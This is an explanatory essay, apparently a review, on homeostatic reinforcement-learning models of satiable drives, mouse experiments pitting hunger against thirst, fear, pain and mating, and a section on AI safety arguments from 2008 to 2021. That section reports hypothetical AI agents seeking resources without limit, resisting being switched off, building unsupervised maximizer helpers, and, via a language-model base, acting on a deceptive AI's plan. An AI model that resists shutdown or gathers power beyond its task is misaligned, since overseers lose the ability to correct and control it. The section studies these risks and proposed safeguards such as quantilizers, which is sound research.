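The proof covers an agent whose only reward is relief. The factor 1 − γ makes no difference there, because multiplying every policy's penalty by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. The factor matters when the agent also earns a second reward, because the best policy then maximizes the discounted sum of that reward minus (1 − γ)D, where D is the total drive. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a total drive of 9 subtracts only 0.09 per step.

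In another illustration outside Keramati and Gutkin's model, an agent works in a cold room for a reward of 0.1 a step. The cold keeps its total drive at 9. If the agent leaves, it warms up at once and receives a single reward of 9, but loses the job permanently. At a discount factor of 0.99, staying for ever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10, so the agent stays. It will not leave later either, because it faces the same choice between 10 and 9 at every step.

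| Discount factor | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Pay above which the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 100 | 9 | 0.009 |

The further ahead the agent looks, the less pay it takes to keep it in the cold, because it receives the reward for warming up only once but is paid at every step it stays. If a designer instead subtracted the total drive from the agent's reward at every step, each step in the cold would bring a penalty of 9 and pay of 0.1, and the agent would leave at any of these discount factors. Without pay, both reward schemes lead to the same behaviour, so an experimenter who tested only bodily needs could not tell them apart.

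The choice of scheme also matters for the hungry worker whose job pays 6 a step. If that agent looks far ahead, it gains (1 − γ) × 6 by putting off a meal for one step, because its pay comes sooner. When reward is relief, the agent loses (1 − γ)(2a − 1) by waiting. The factor 1 − γ cancels, so the agent still waits for a deficit of 4. When the designer subtracts the total drive from the reward at every step, the agent loses the full 2a − 1 by waiting and gains only 0.06 at a discount factor of 0.99, so it eats as soon as it has a deficit of 1. Hunger in people seems to work at least partly like this second scheme, since it is unpleasant for as long as it lasts.

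*"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* describes a related version of homeostatic reward that uses potential-based shaping, which gives a program extra rewards to guide its learning without changing which policy is best. The usual shaping formula would reward each step with the drive before it minus γ times the drive after it. When these rewards are discounted and added up, all the later drives cancel, and the total is always the initial drive, D₀, whatever the agent does. Such a reward could help a program learn where food is, but even the lowest wage would outweigh it in the choice of the best policy. In Keramati and Gutkin's version, a drive competes with a rival only through the small remainder that doesn't cancel, (1 − γ)D.

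None of these calculations includes death, which would give a far-sighted agent another reason to look after itself. If each step in the cold carried a one per cent chance of death, and death ended all reward, staying would be worth only about 5 at a discount factor of 0.99, and the agent would leave. But it would have to know about the danger, and the simulated agents in the model start without knowing about it.

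### When taste misjudges the deficit

So far the agent has known exactly how much each meal reduces its deficit, but a real animal gets its reward long before it has digested the food. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and other sensations to estimate how much the food will reduce the deficit, and calculates the reward from that estimate. The deficit itself changes only by the true amount. Saccharin tastes as if it will relieve hunger, so animals work for it even though it contains no calories. Food delivered into a vein has no taste, and animals do not find it rewarding although it relieves hunger.

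McFarland's experiments on thirsty animals show that reward and satiation can have different causes. The animals learned to peck a green key for water. McFarland then disconnected that key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for some animals and the same amount straight to the stomach for others. The animals that could taste the water switched to the yellow key and pecked until they were no longer thirsty. The others never switched, even though the yellow key would have relieved their thirst. When McFarland varied how much of the water went to the mouth and how much to the stomach, the animals stopped after the same total amount.

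An animal can therefore neglect a need because the food or drink that would meet it does not taste as if it would. It can also keep eating after the need is met. Keramati and Gutkin represent very palatable food, rich in fat, sugar or salt, by adding a fixed bonus T to the reward for each portion. They show that when the total drive equals the square of the deviation from the setpoint, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K), where K is the true nutritional content of a portion, or making the body underestimate how full it is by that amount.

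For example, if each portion contains one unit and carries a bonus of 4, the reward for another portion when the agent is x units above the setpoint is x² − (x + 1)² + 4, or 3 − 2x. The agent will take another portion when it is one unit above but not when it is two above, so it stops two units over its setpoint, which matches the formula. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, agents that began with a deficit of 50 and had ordinary food settled at the setpoint. Those with palatable food of the same nutritional content settled above it and ate more in total. When agents could choose between the two, they preferred the palatable food.

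The agent stops eating even though the bonus never runs out, because each extra unit does more harm than the last. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) considers a version that counts only deficits, so that a sated agent has no reason to return to the threshold of hunger. But without a penalty for excess, an agent would go on eating palatable food forever, since every portion would still earn the bonus. The penalty also fails to stop an agent whose reward has no effect on the body, such as a rat pressing a lever for brain stimulation, because T/(2K) grows without limit as K shrinks towards zero.

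### Later versions of the model

In the 2014 model, the body doesn't change when the agent does nothing, so an agent that reached its setpoint could rest there indefinitely. Laurencon and colleagues gave their simulated agent a body that runs down continuously and gets tired. The agent learned where to find several resources and went to them according to its needs. They left out Konidaris and Barto's priority weights, arguing that an agent that explores its surroundings can learn which resources are hard to get.

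Other researchers have used the model to explain disorders of motivation. Yoshida and colleagues describe one account of cocaine addiction, in which the setpoint is no longer fixed, and one of depression, in which a distorted drive function makes people avoid experiences that would otherwise be rewarding. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) extends homeostatic reward to pairs of agents, some of which can observe each other's internal state.

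Juechems and Summerfield would bring money into the model as well, by suggesting that people set themselves financial goals, which then work as setpoints. A person saving towards $10,000 would have a satiable motive and would stop saving on reaching that amount. But if they then chose a goal of $20,000, and later $40,000, they might never stop, even though each goal was finite. Their total reward would depend on how the model treats a change of setpoint. If choosing a higher goal counts as a new deficit, the person immediately loses as much reward as they will later gain by reaching it. If it does not, they can keep earning reward by raising their goals and reaching them, so the series of satiable goals works as an insatiable motive.

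## Why a bounded goal need not bound behaviour: the AI safety argument, 2008 to 2021

The agent in Keramati and Gutkin's model can rest at its setpoint because it knows its deficit exactly and nothing disturbs its body while it rests. AI safety researchers have mostly worried about agents that lack both advantages. Several concluded that such an agent could act without limit even if its goal were modest.

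The argument started with *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008), which claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, but they are not drives in the sense that hunger is, because they have no setpoint. An AI would seek resources because they help it achieve almost any other goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions one exception, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

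In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned whether an agent with a small goal would need few resources, even if it valued them only as a means. His example is an AI whose only goal is to make at least a million paperclips. It has reason to continue after making a million, because its sensors or memory could be wrong and it can never be completely certain that it has made enough. Each extra paperclip makes success very slightly more probable, and the AI loses nothing by making more because it has no other goal.

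A met goal can lead to further action in three ways. The agent might try to raise the probability that it has succeeded, defend what it has achieved against future threats, or build a helper that keeps working after the agent is satisfied.

### The pursuit of certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares give an even simpler example in *Can the AI be satisfied*. An AI that wants only to paint a particular car red could still spend extra energy making sure the car was red. How much it would spend depends on what else it could do with the energy.

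Suppose an agent values success at 1 and failure at 0. If it spends nothing, it will certainly fail, and each unit of resources it spends halves the chance of failure. The first unit adds 0.5 to its expected value, the second adds 0.25, and the tenth adds 0.00098. Every further unit still adds something, so an agent with no other use for its resources has no reason to stop.

Now suppose the agent could put each unit to another use worth 0.001. The ninth unit spent on certainty adds 0.00195, but the tenth adds less than 0.001. The agent therefore stops after nine units and accepts a 1 in 512 chance of failure.

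The table shows how many units the agent uses for rivals of different values. The last column is for a harder task, where the chance of failure after *n* units is 1/(*n* + 1).

| Value of one unit in the rival use | Units spent if each halves the chance of failure | Units spent on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 31 |
| 0.000001 | 19 | 999 |
| 0.000000000001 | 39 | 999,999 |
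| 0 | no limit | no limit |

When each unit of effort halves the chance of failure, even an extremely weak competing value stops the agent early. Making that value a billion times weaker, from 0.001 to a trillionth, adds only 30 units of effort. On the harder task, the same change adds nearly a million. A designer who relies on a weak competing value therefore has to know how quickly extra effort reduces the chance of failure.

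The competing value may not leave any resources unused. If it is an open-ended project, the agent uses everything after the ninth unit for it, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares think one insatiable preference is enough to cause trouble. The agent will leave the rest alone only if it sees some value in doing so, for example because it dislikes using resources.

It also matters whether the agent can still change the outcome. An agent that wants a million paperclips to exist can always make a few more in case it miscounted. An agent that wanted a car to be red at noon yesterday can no longer affect the car's colour at that time, though another inspection could change its beliefs about it. A goal with a deadline therefore gives the agent no reason to keep acting after the deadline passes, unless it values certainty for its own sake.

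### Defending a goal that has been met

The owner of a red car may also worry that someone will paint it blue. *Can the AI be satisfied* suggests that an AI that had to defend one thing until the end of time would want to gather matter and build defences throughout the universe, in case distant aliens arrived millions of years later.

The agent's discount factor determines whether the aliens matter to it. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every year the car stays red, and a future threat will end those rewards unless it prepares now. The table shows how much of the total discounted reward it would lose by not preparing.

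| Discount factor per year | Threat in 100 years | Threat in 10,000 years | Threat in a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 0.999999 | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has almost nothing to gain from preparing for aliens. But because that gain is "practically 0" rather than zero, discounting stops the preparations only if the agent has some other use for the materials. The agent also still has good reason to guard against threats in its own century, including people who might switch it off. A goal with an end date, such as keeping the car red until Friday, gives the agent no reason to defend the car's colour afterwards.

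### Satisficers and their helpers

A designer could instead build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option above a threshold. Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that this would not make an AI safe. In his example, the threshold applies to expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If each paperclip is worth 1 and the threshold is 9, the agent meets the threshold once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten.

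A maximizer always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, so it produces at least as much expected utility as a satisficer with the same goal, unless other agents punish maximizers. If the satisficer's plan for reaching its threshold is complicated and it can easily rewrite its own program, the easiest way to reach the threshold may be to turn itself into a maximizer.

A reader of Armstrong's post described a case in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself as a maximizer. Sally, whose threshold is nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so before the toss she can expect only 8.5. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten, which raises her expectation to 9 and meets her threshold. She could get the same result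 without rewriting herself if she could commit to a complete plan before the toss, but she would then be behaving as a maximizer anyway.

Most satisficers are not in Sally's position. Armstrong's inequality shows that a maximizer would do at least as well, but a satisficer that can reach its threshold unaided is indifferent to doing better. "Want" in his title is therefore too strong for these cases. This indifference is still a problem, because the designer has given the agent no reason to avoid the dangerous option.

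The result also depends on whether the designer's limit applies to the average or to each outcome. Suppose an agent can take a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The gamble yields ten paperclips on average, so Armstrong's satisficer would be content with it. If the designer instead caps the value of each outcome at nine paperclips, the prize counts as only nine and the gamble is almost worthless. An agent with this cap would not want to hand control to an uncapped maximizer, which would accept such gambles. But its expected value reaches nine only if it is certain of getting at least nine paperclips, so unlike the satisficer, it has a reason to pursue certainty.

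Even an agent that never rewrites itself could build a separate maximizer to gather resources for it. Another of Armstrong's readers pointed out that this maximizer might keep running unsupervised after the satisficer was satisfied. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the satisficer to a very lazy person who sees an easy way to create a harder-working mind and leaves all the work to it.

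An agent with several needs might have more reason to be careful about the helpers it builds, since a machine that maximized its supply of food could use up its water. One reply in the discussion was that the agent could combine its needs into a single score, its surplus in whichever need it has met least well, and build a machine to maximize that. This would protect every need in the score, but nothing left out of it. The reader who had raised the objection answered that the more needs the score covers, the harder it is to satisfy them all while ruining everything else that people care about.

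*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* predicts that training an AI not to build such helpers would produce only a superficial fix, which would not last as the AI became more capable and modified itself. Yudkowsky and Soares think that acting forcefully on the world is a simpler and more stable way to plan than using little force and never building anything that uses more. They present this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem, but they describe no experiment that tests it on a trained system.

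### The power-seeking theorems

These arguments rely on imagined agents. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, whose final version appeared in 2021, proved a related claim about optimal policies, the policies that collect the most reward. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure an agent's power in a state *s*, they consider many possible reward functions *R*, each of which assigns a reward to every state, and take an average:

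power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here γ is the discount factor and *V*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect under *R*, starting from *s*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for already being in *s*, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing with the agent's horizon. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

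The theorems rest on a counting argument. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates it with a simplified version of the video game *Pac-Man*, in which a ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. Dying is best in two of them and surviving in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove that, for most reward functions, an agent maximizing its average reward over unlimited time will avoid a state it can never leave, such as being switched off, if it could settle in several other states instead.

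"Most" here means most of the ways of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states, whether or not a designer would choose them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, but think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage power-seeking. The proofs also assume that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe its state fully and follows an optimal policy, and that one set of options includes a copy of the other. Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of optimality and showed that the same tendency appears in many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing the agent's target can redirect its choices.

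The 2021 theorems cover finite worlds, where every goal is bounded because some state has the highest reward. The theorems therefore support Omohundro's claim that even an agent with a limited goal will usually want to survive. But they do not show that such an agent will keep acting once it has met its goal. For example, a Pac-Man player who wants the cherry avoids the ghost, eats the cherry and is finished. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

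Easily satisfied goals also weaken the tendency to survive. Suppose two of the three endings are worth 1 and the third is worth 0. There are three ways to assign these values. In one, dying is worth 0 and the agent avoids it. In the other two, dying and one of the fruits are both worth 1, so the agent has no preference between them. An agent content with many outcomes will often be indifferent to being switched off, although it won't seek to be switched off either.

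### Choosing at random from the better actions

The main design to come out of this debate was the quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks these by expected utility and picks one at random from the top 10 per cent, or some other fraction. Its goal steers it towards useful actions, and the base distribution makes bizarre ones unlikely.

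Choosing at random from the top 10 per cent of the base distribution makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was under that distribution. If no action has negative harm, the expected harm is therefore also at most ten times as high. Choosing from the top 1 per cent raises the limit to 100 times. These limits hold however badly the designer has specified the goal.

The same reasoning answers the objection about helpers. If people would build an unrestrained maximizer once in a million cases, a quantilizer choosing from the top 10 per cent of their actions would do so at most once in 100,000. Armstrong's satisficer has no such limit, because it can choose any action that meets the threshold.

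The limits are less reassuring when the agent makes many choices. Suppose one in 10,000 base actions leads to disaster, and all the disastrous actions rank near the top because the goal is badly specified.

| Fraction the agent chooses from | Chance of disaster in one choice | Chance of disaster in 1,000 independent choices |
|---|---|---|
| All base actions | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 63% |
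| Top 1% | 1% | over 99.99% |

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A learning agent can avoid repeated choices if it can find a good state and stay there. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that visits every state, picks one at random from those where the observed reward met a high threshold, and stays there. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and one state in 100 has a false reward, the agent loses at most 0.19 per step in the long run with a suitable threshold. This requires that the agent can visit every state once without coming to harm.

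A quantilizer is also only as safe as its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and asks where a trusted base distribution would come from. Turner and Tadepalli found that power-seeking returns if the base distribution weights all available options equally, so the protection depends on which kinds of action the distribution makes rare.

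*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a language model trained on human writing as the base. The model might produce the plan of a bad person who thinks of himself as good, or of a deceptive AI pretending to be human. Selecting more strictly makes the agent more capable but also more likely to act on such a plan. It also takes more samples, about 1,000 to find an action in the top thousandth. A reader suggested training a second model on the selected outputs to reduce the computation, but this would not make the original base any safer.

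The limit on expected cost also gives no protection if that cost is infinite under the base distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) tested a related danger by drawing up to 65,536 options and choosing the one with the highest score, which was the sum of its true value and a random error. When the errors followed a normal distribution, choosing from more options kept improving the true value. When they followed a Lévy distribution, which often produces enormous outliers, the true value never rose significantly above the average for an unselected option, because the chosen option scored highest due to its error. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring options instead of always taking the highest, but it relies on the same scores.

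Researchers now understand these limits better, but they have not turned the idea into a working design for advanced AI. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a 2026 discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one participant still called how to train a quantilizer "an open problem".

### What a nearly satisfied agent could lose

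According to a more recent reply to the original argument, a bounded agent may always want a little more, but it can have reason not to take risks to get it. After nine units in the halving example, the agent has a 99.8 per cent chance of success. Suppose it could seize enough resources to make success certain, but would lose everything if the attempt failed. It should try only if the attempt is more than 99.8 per cent likely to work. This reason for caution disappears if a failed attempt would leave the agent's achievement intact.

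*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value resources in a similar way. It suggests valuing wealth of *w* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), which rises towards a ceiling of 1. Each extra $69 halves the remaining gap. An AI with exactly these preferences would choose a 51 per cent chance of $394 over a 50 per cent chance of owning the universe. *Risk-Averse AIs* acknowledges that such an AI would still rebel if it were nearly certain to succeed.

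Diminishing marginal value would not be enough to stop an AI from using up the world's resources to make sure it had finished a task, though a reader of Forethought's newsletter hoped it would also prevent this. In the halving example, each unit is worth half as much as the one before, but the agent still never stops if resources are free and taking them is safe.

The proposal partly answers the charge that modest agents are unstable. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that an AI with this curve has consistent preferences, so nobody could lead it through a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that leave it worse off overall. It would therefore not need to change its preferences to avoid such losses. It might still build a helper, but it would have a reason to give the helper the same curve, because a helper that valued every dollar equally would gamble away a safe $394 for a small chance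 at the universe.

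## Experiments with several drives in one brain or one learning agent, 2016 to 2024

The debate about bounded goals mostly concerned hypothetical machines. In mice, researchers can test directly how drives compete, because they can switch a drive on at will. They put a light-sensitive protein into AgRP neurons, hypothalamic cells that become active during hunger, and shine light on them through an optical fibre. This makes even a well-fed mouse seek food and eat, so researchers can study the drive separately from the lack of food that normally triggers it.

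### Hunger against thirst and fear

Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger-driven motivational state competition*, tested hunger against thirst, fear and social needs. They made thirsty mice hungry, either by withholding food for 24 hours or by activating their AgRP neurons. In both cases the mice ate more and drank less, according to Medical Xpress' *Hunger may be more motivating than thirst, anxiety, or fear* (2016). Live Science's *Feel Controlled by Your Hunger?* reports that hungry and thirsty mice chose food over water, while thirsty but well-fed mice chose to drink.

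A mouse can't keep putting food before water for long, partly because dry food makes it thirsty. Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019), in *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, found that mice that ate more dry food also drank more.

Whether hunger overcomes fear depends partly on timing. Jikomes, Ramesh and colleagues (2016) found in *Pre-emptive stimulation of AgRP neurons in fed mice enables conditioned food seeking* that hungry mice took the most electric shocks to stay near food. Activating AgRP neurons also made fed mice seek food under threat, but only if the activation began before the mice entered the threatening place.

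*AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects* reports that mice were much less anxious after 24 hours without food than after 12 on two standard tests, which score how readily a mouse enters exposed areas. In Burnett and Li's experiment, the effect of hunger on anxiety also depended on where the food was, according to Neuroscience News' *Hunger May Be More Motivating Than Thirst, Anxiety or Fear*.

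A predator can reverse the result. *Toggling between food-seeking and self-preservation behaviors via hypothalamic response networks* reports that mice sought and ate less food when a predator was present, and that the predator also suppressed their AgRP neurons. A greater need for calories partly restored food seeking. In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the drive follows directly from the deficit, so a competing drive can exceed it but not reduce it. In these mice, the threat also weakened the hunger signal itself, although their bodies needed as much food as before. This means a satiable drive can be less protected from competing drives than the formula suggests.

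Hunger can weaken fear in a similar way. The Transmitter's *Should I stay (and eat) or should I go?* describes work by Henning Fenselau's team, who found that active AgRP neurons strengthen hunger signals and weaken anxiety signals in a brain region that helps regulate emotional responses. It also describes unpublished results from Nicholas Betley's team at the University of Pennsylvania, who exposed mice to a predator's scent. The mice prioritized food only when the team activated a large number of their hunger neurons, and that number varied between mice.

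Thirst and fear are both satiable, since a mouse can drink enough or reach safety. These experiments therefore show that hunger often overrides other satiable motives, but not whether it would override an insatiable one.

### Which kinds of pain hunger suppresses

In 2018 Betley's team reported that hunger suppresses inflammatory pain in mice but not brief, acute pain. They injected formalin, an irritant, into a mouse's paw and timed how long the mouse licked it. The injection causes a sharp pain for about five minutes, and inflammation later causes a longer-lasting one. Six mice that had gone 24 hours without food licked the paw less than six fed mice during the inflammatory phase, but just as much during the first five minutes. Hunger also made no difference to how mice reacted to brief heat or pressure.

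Hunger seems to make pain itself less unpleasant to mice, so hungry mice probably don't lick less only because they are busy looking for food. Neuroscience News' *Being Hungry Turns Off Perception of Chronic Pain* reports that fed mice avoided a place where they had been in inflammatory pain, while hungry mice did not. According to The Transmitter, activating about 300 hunger neurons that connect to the parabrachial nucleus, a region that processes pain signals, almost completely stopped the longer-lasting pain.

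Acute pain, by contrast, suppresses both appetite and the activity of the hunger neurons. Betley points out that an animal with an injury that takes months to heal can't just stay in its nest. Sudden pain requires a response within seconds, but the response to an inflamed paw can wait until the animal has eaten. How long a need can wait may therefore matter as much as how strong it is.

The result may not hold for all rodents. *Fasting is a physiological stimulus of vagus-mediated enhancement of nociception* (2003) found that a 48-hour fast made female rats react more strongly to formalin but had no effect on males. Both the species and the length of the fast differed from Betley's experiment, so it is unclear which explains the disagreement.

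### Hunger against mating

In 2019, Burnett and colleagues put a sexually receptive female into the cage of each of 16 male mice for 20 minutes. They tested each male when it was fed, after 18 and 48 hours without food, and when it was fed but they had activated its AgRP neurons, either during the test or for 20 minutes beforehand. They recorded, second by second, whether the male was eating, drinking, grooming, courting or mating.

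When food was available, hungrier males spent less time on mating, and males whose AgRP neurons were active during the test spent the least. Without food in the cage, hunger made no clear difference to the time they spent on mating. So, for at least 20 minutes, a severe deficit did not control the animals' behaviour when they could do nothing about it. Over several days a hungry mouse would presumably leave to look for food, but these mice could not leave.

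The female's presence also reduced how much the males ate, at every level of hunger. After she left, they ate more than they did at the same point in tests without a female, so they made up at least part of the missed food. A male visitor did not reduce the residents' eating, and hungrier residents were less aggressive towards him.

The drive to mate may outweigh moderate hunger. Technology Networks' *Mice Choose Sex Over Food Even When Hungry* describes a study in which mice that had gone without food overnight preferred a mouse of the opposite sex to food. Neuroscience News' *Leptin Helps Hungry Mice Choose Sex Over Food* links this preference to a group of neurons in the lateral hypothalamus that limit eating and drinking and promote social contact even in hungry or thirsty animals. The degree of hunger could explain why these findings seem to conflict with the claim that hunger outweighs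 social needs. In the 2019 experiment, males cut back most on mating after 48 hours without food or when their AgRP neurons were active.

Hunger's effect on other behaviour can level off as a fast continues. *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (2025) found that food deprivation made some virgin female mice attack pups. The proportion that attacked rose with the length of the fast but levelled off after three hours, although their need for food kept growing. If hunger's effect on the choice to eat levelled off in the same way, a strong enough competing motive could outweigh it however great the need for food. But attacking pups differs from choosing food, and the males' mating time was still falling between 18 and 48 hours of fasting.

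None of this tests an insatiable motive either. Burnett and colleagues themselves describe the reproductive drive as "satiable".

### How mice switch between food and water

Aristotle asked whether a person who was equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck between food and water, and later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) tested this in 15 mice deprived of both food and water. Each mouse had two spouts within equal reach, one with salted liquid food and one with water. A smell signalled that both were available, and the mouse's first lick determined which one it received. In 22 sessions, the mice made hundreds of choices and continued until they were sated with both.

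The mice took one reward many times in a row and then suddenly switched to the other, rather than choosing at random. The lengths of these runs fit a constant chance of about 6 per cent that a run ends at each choice, which gives an average run of about 16 choices. This behaviour doesn't fit a fixed ranking of needs, which would lead the mice to satisfy one need completely before turning to the other. It also doesn't fit Keramati and Gutkin's model, in which the mice would always relieve the larger deficit, and so would even out the two needs and then alternate regularly.

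The researchers estimated a mouse's hunger and thirst at any moment from how much food and water it went on to take before it stopped. Mice were more likely to choose water when they were thirstier relative to their hunger, but their previous choice predicted the next one better than their needs did. They repeated the previous choice more than 90 per cent of the time when the two needs were roughly balanced, and generally more than 80 per cent of the time even when the other need was larger.

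Burnett and Li's mice had put food before water. The results may differ because Richman and colleagues followed their mice until both needs were satisfied, so they could see switches between food and water that a shorter test would miss. The mice had met both needs by the end of a session, but each need had gone unmet for long stretches.

The researchers also activated thirst neurons for ten seconds at a time in two mice that were hungry but not thirsty. The mice sometimes switched to water. When they did, they kept choosing it for at least ten seconds after the stimulation stopped.

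In the second before the smell arrived, about 20 per cent of the neurons recorded in seven mice carried information about what the mouse was going to choose. These neurons were spread across many brain regions. The recordings suggest that the choices persist because the mouse is already in a food-seeking or water-seeking state before it has anything to choose between, so it does not have to compare two equal needs when it chooses.

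Richman and colleagues model this state as a ball rolling over a landscape with two wells, one for food and one for water. A stronger need makes its well deeper, and the well becomes shallower as the mouse eats or drinks. The ball tends to roll downhill, but random jolts occasionally knock it from one well into the other. The model predicts that the longer a mouse has to wait between choices, the more likely it is to switch, even if its needs stay the same, and the mice did so.

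### A well that never gets shallower

In the experiment, both wells became shallower because both needs were satiable. A well whose depth never changes could represent an insatiable motive. Richman and colleagues' model does not include such a well, but adding one shows another way a drive can lose the competition for behaviour.

The time random jolts take to knock a ball out of a well grows roughly exponentially with the well's depth relative to the strength of the jolts. If a typical stay in a well of depth *d* lasts e*ᵈ* minutes, an animal would spend about 20 minutes at a time on a rival motive of depth 3, and two and a half hours on one of depth 5. At a depth of 10, a stay would last about 15 days, and the animal would die of thirst before it ended.

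Growing hunger would not necessarily make the animal switch to food, because a deeper food well helps only once the ball has left the other one. In a real brain, the need for food might also lower the barrier between the wells. Richman and colleagues' mice became less likely to repeat a choice as the opposing need grew, but only slightly. A drive may therefore need some randomness in behaviour to avoid being shut out. Richman and colleagues note that with too little noise relative to the slopes of the wells, the system gets stuck and stops switching.

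This gives another possible explanation for why half of Rossi and Stutz's rats ignored food for four days while they could stimulate their own brains. The rats may have valued the stimulation more than food at every moment, or they may have been in a state they could hardly leave. An experimenter could tell the two apart by briefly interrupting the stimulation and seeing whether the rats went back to it or started to eat.

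### A simulated animal with two appetites

Researchers can give a simulated animal exactly the drives they choose. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) built a four-legged agent with eight motorized joints and placed it in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue balls of food. A neural network controlled the joints based on the position of the agent's body, the distance to nearby food and the levels of two imaginary nutrients, also called red and blue.

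Each nutrient has a setpoint of 0, and the agent dies if either level goes above 1 or below −1. In the basic version, both levels fall by 0.00015 at each 0.05-second step, and each ball restores 0.1 of its own nutrient. An agent that starts at its setpoints dies after about five and a half minutes if it eats nothing, and has to eat about 80 balls of each colour to survive a full 50-minute episode.

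The total drive is the sum of the squared distances from the two setpoints, and the reward is 100 times the fall in this total, minus small penalties for effort and for tilting the body. For example, a red ball brings a reward of 9 when the deficit in red is 0.5, and −1 when red is at its setpoint. Because the drive is a sum, a deficit in blue does not change the reward for a red ball, unlike in the version of Keramati and Gutkin's model where thirst makes food less rewarding.

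The agent had to learn to move its joints so that it could walk to food, as agents had in earlier work with this kind of reward. Yoshida and colleagues were more interested in how much of each nutrient an agent ate over a long period when it could not satisfy both appetites at once.

Biologists study the same conflict by giving an animal only one food with the wrong balance of nutrients. The animal must eat too much of one nutrient, too little of the other, or both. Suppose the target is 10 units each of red and blue, but the only food contains three units of red for every unit of blue. The table shows the result under three rules biologists use to describe how animals compromise.

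| Rule | Red eaten | Blue eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Closest distance: get as near as possible to the two targets together | 12 | 4 |
| Equal distance: exceed one target by as much as the other falls short | 15 | 5 |
| No interaction: ignore red and meet the target for blue | 30 | 10 |

Under the closest-distance rule, the animal gets less than half the blue it needs, although both appetites are satiable and food is plentiful. It stops eating because the harm from more red would outweigh the benefit of more blue. The squared penalty for excess keeps an animal with only one appetite from overeating, but here it leaves another appetite unmet.

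Yoshida and colleagues reproduced the three patterns by changing how the agent's body used food, but not its reward formula. For the equal-distance rule, for instance, they let a surplus of one nutrient make up for a shortage of the other. They also found that changing the weights on the two appetites changed the long-term diet. In the example above, giving blue nine times the weight of red would raise the closest-distance diet to 20 units of red and 6.7 of blue.

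Other agents have to balance needs that interact over time. Laurencon and colleagues built an agent that can't act once it becomes too tired, so its other motives can't keep it from resting. In their 2025 review of homeostatic reinforcement learning, Yoshida and colleagues give fever as an example of the body moving away from one setpoint to return to another. They also note that an agent that has found water faces a conflict between staying to drink and exploring for food.

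No motive in the four-legged agent's arena is insatiable. Both nutrients have setpoints, and the agent can avoid the penalties for effort and tilting by standing upright and still. Adding one insatiable motive, such as coins that always bring the same reward, would be enough for a direct test. A ball of food brings a reward of at most 19 before the agent dies of hunger, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would starve collecting coins worth more than that, just as the hungry worker starved when pay was high. The test would show whether a more far-sighted agent learned to stay alive, probably after many deaths in training.

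### One learner or several

The four-legged agent combines its appetites into a single reward and uses one learner to maximize it. A designer could instead give each drive its own learner, which estimates how good every action is for that drive alone. The agent would then add up the estimates for each action and choose the one with the highest total.

Separating the drives can keep them from losing to other rewards when several deficits occur together. In the earlier example with Keramati and Gutkin's formula, an agent with hunger and thirst deficits of 3 got a reward of only 2.9 for either food or water, so it preferred a job that gave a reward of 4 per step. If hunger and thirst each had their own drive, equal to the square of the deficit, food and water would each give a reward of 5, and the agent would stop working to eat or drink. A single learner that added up two separate drives would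 have the same advantage, because it comes from separating the rewards.

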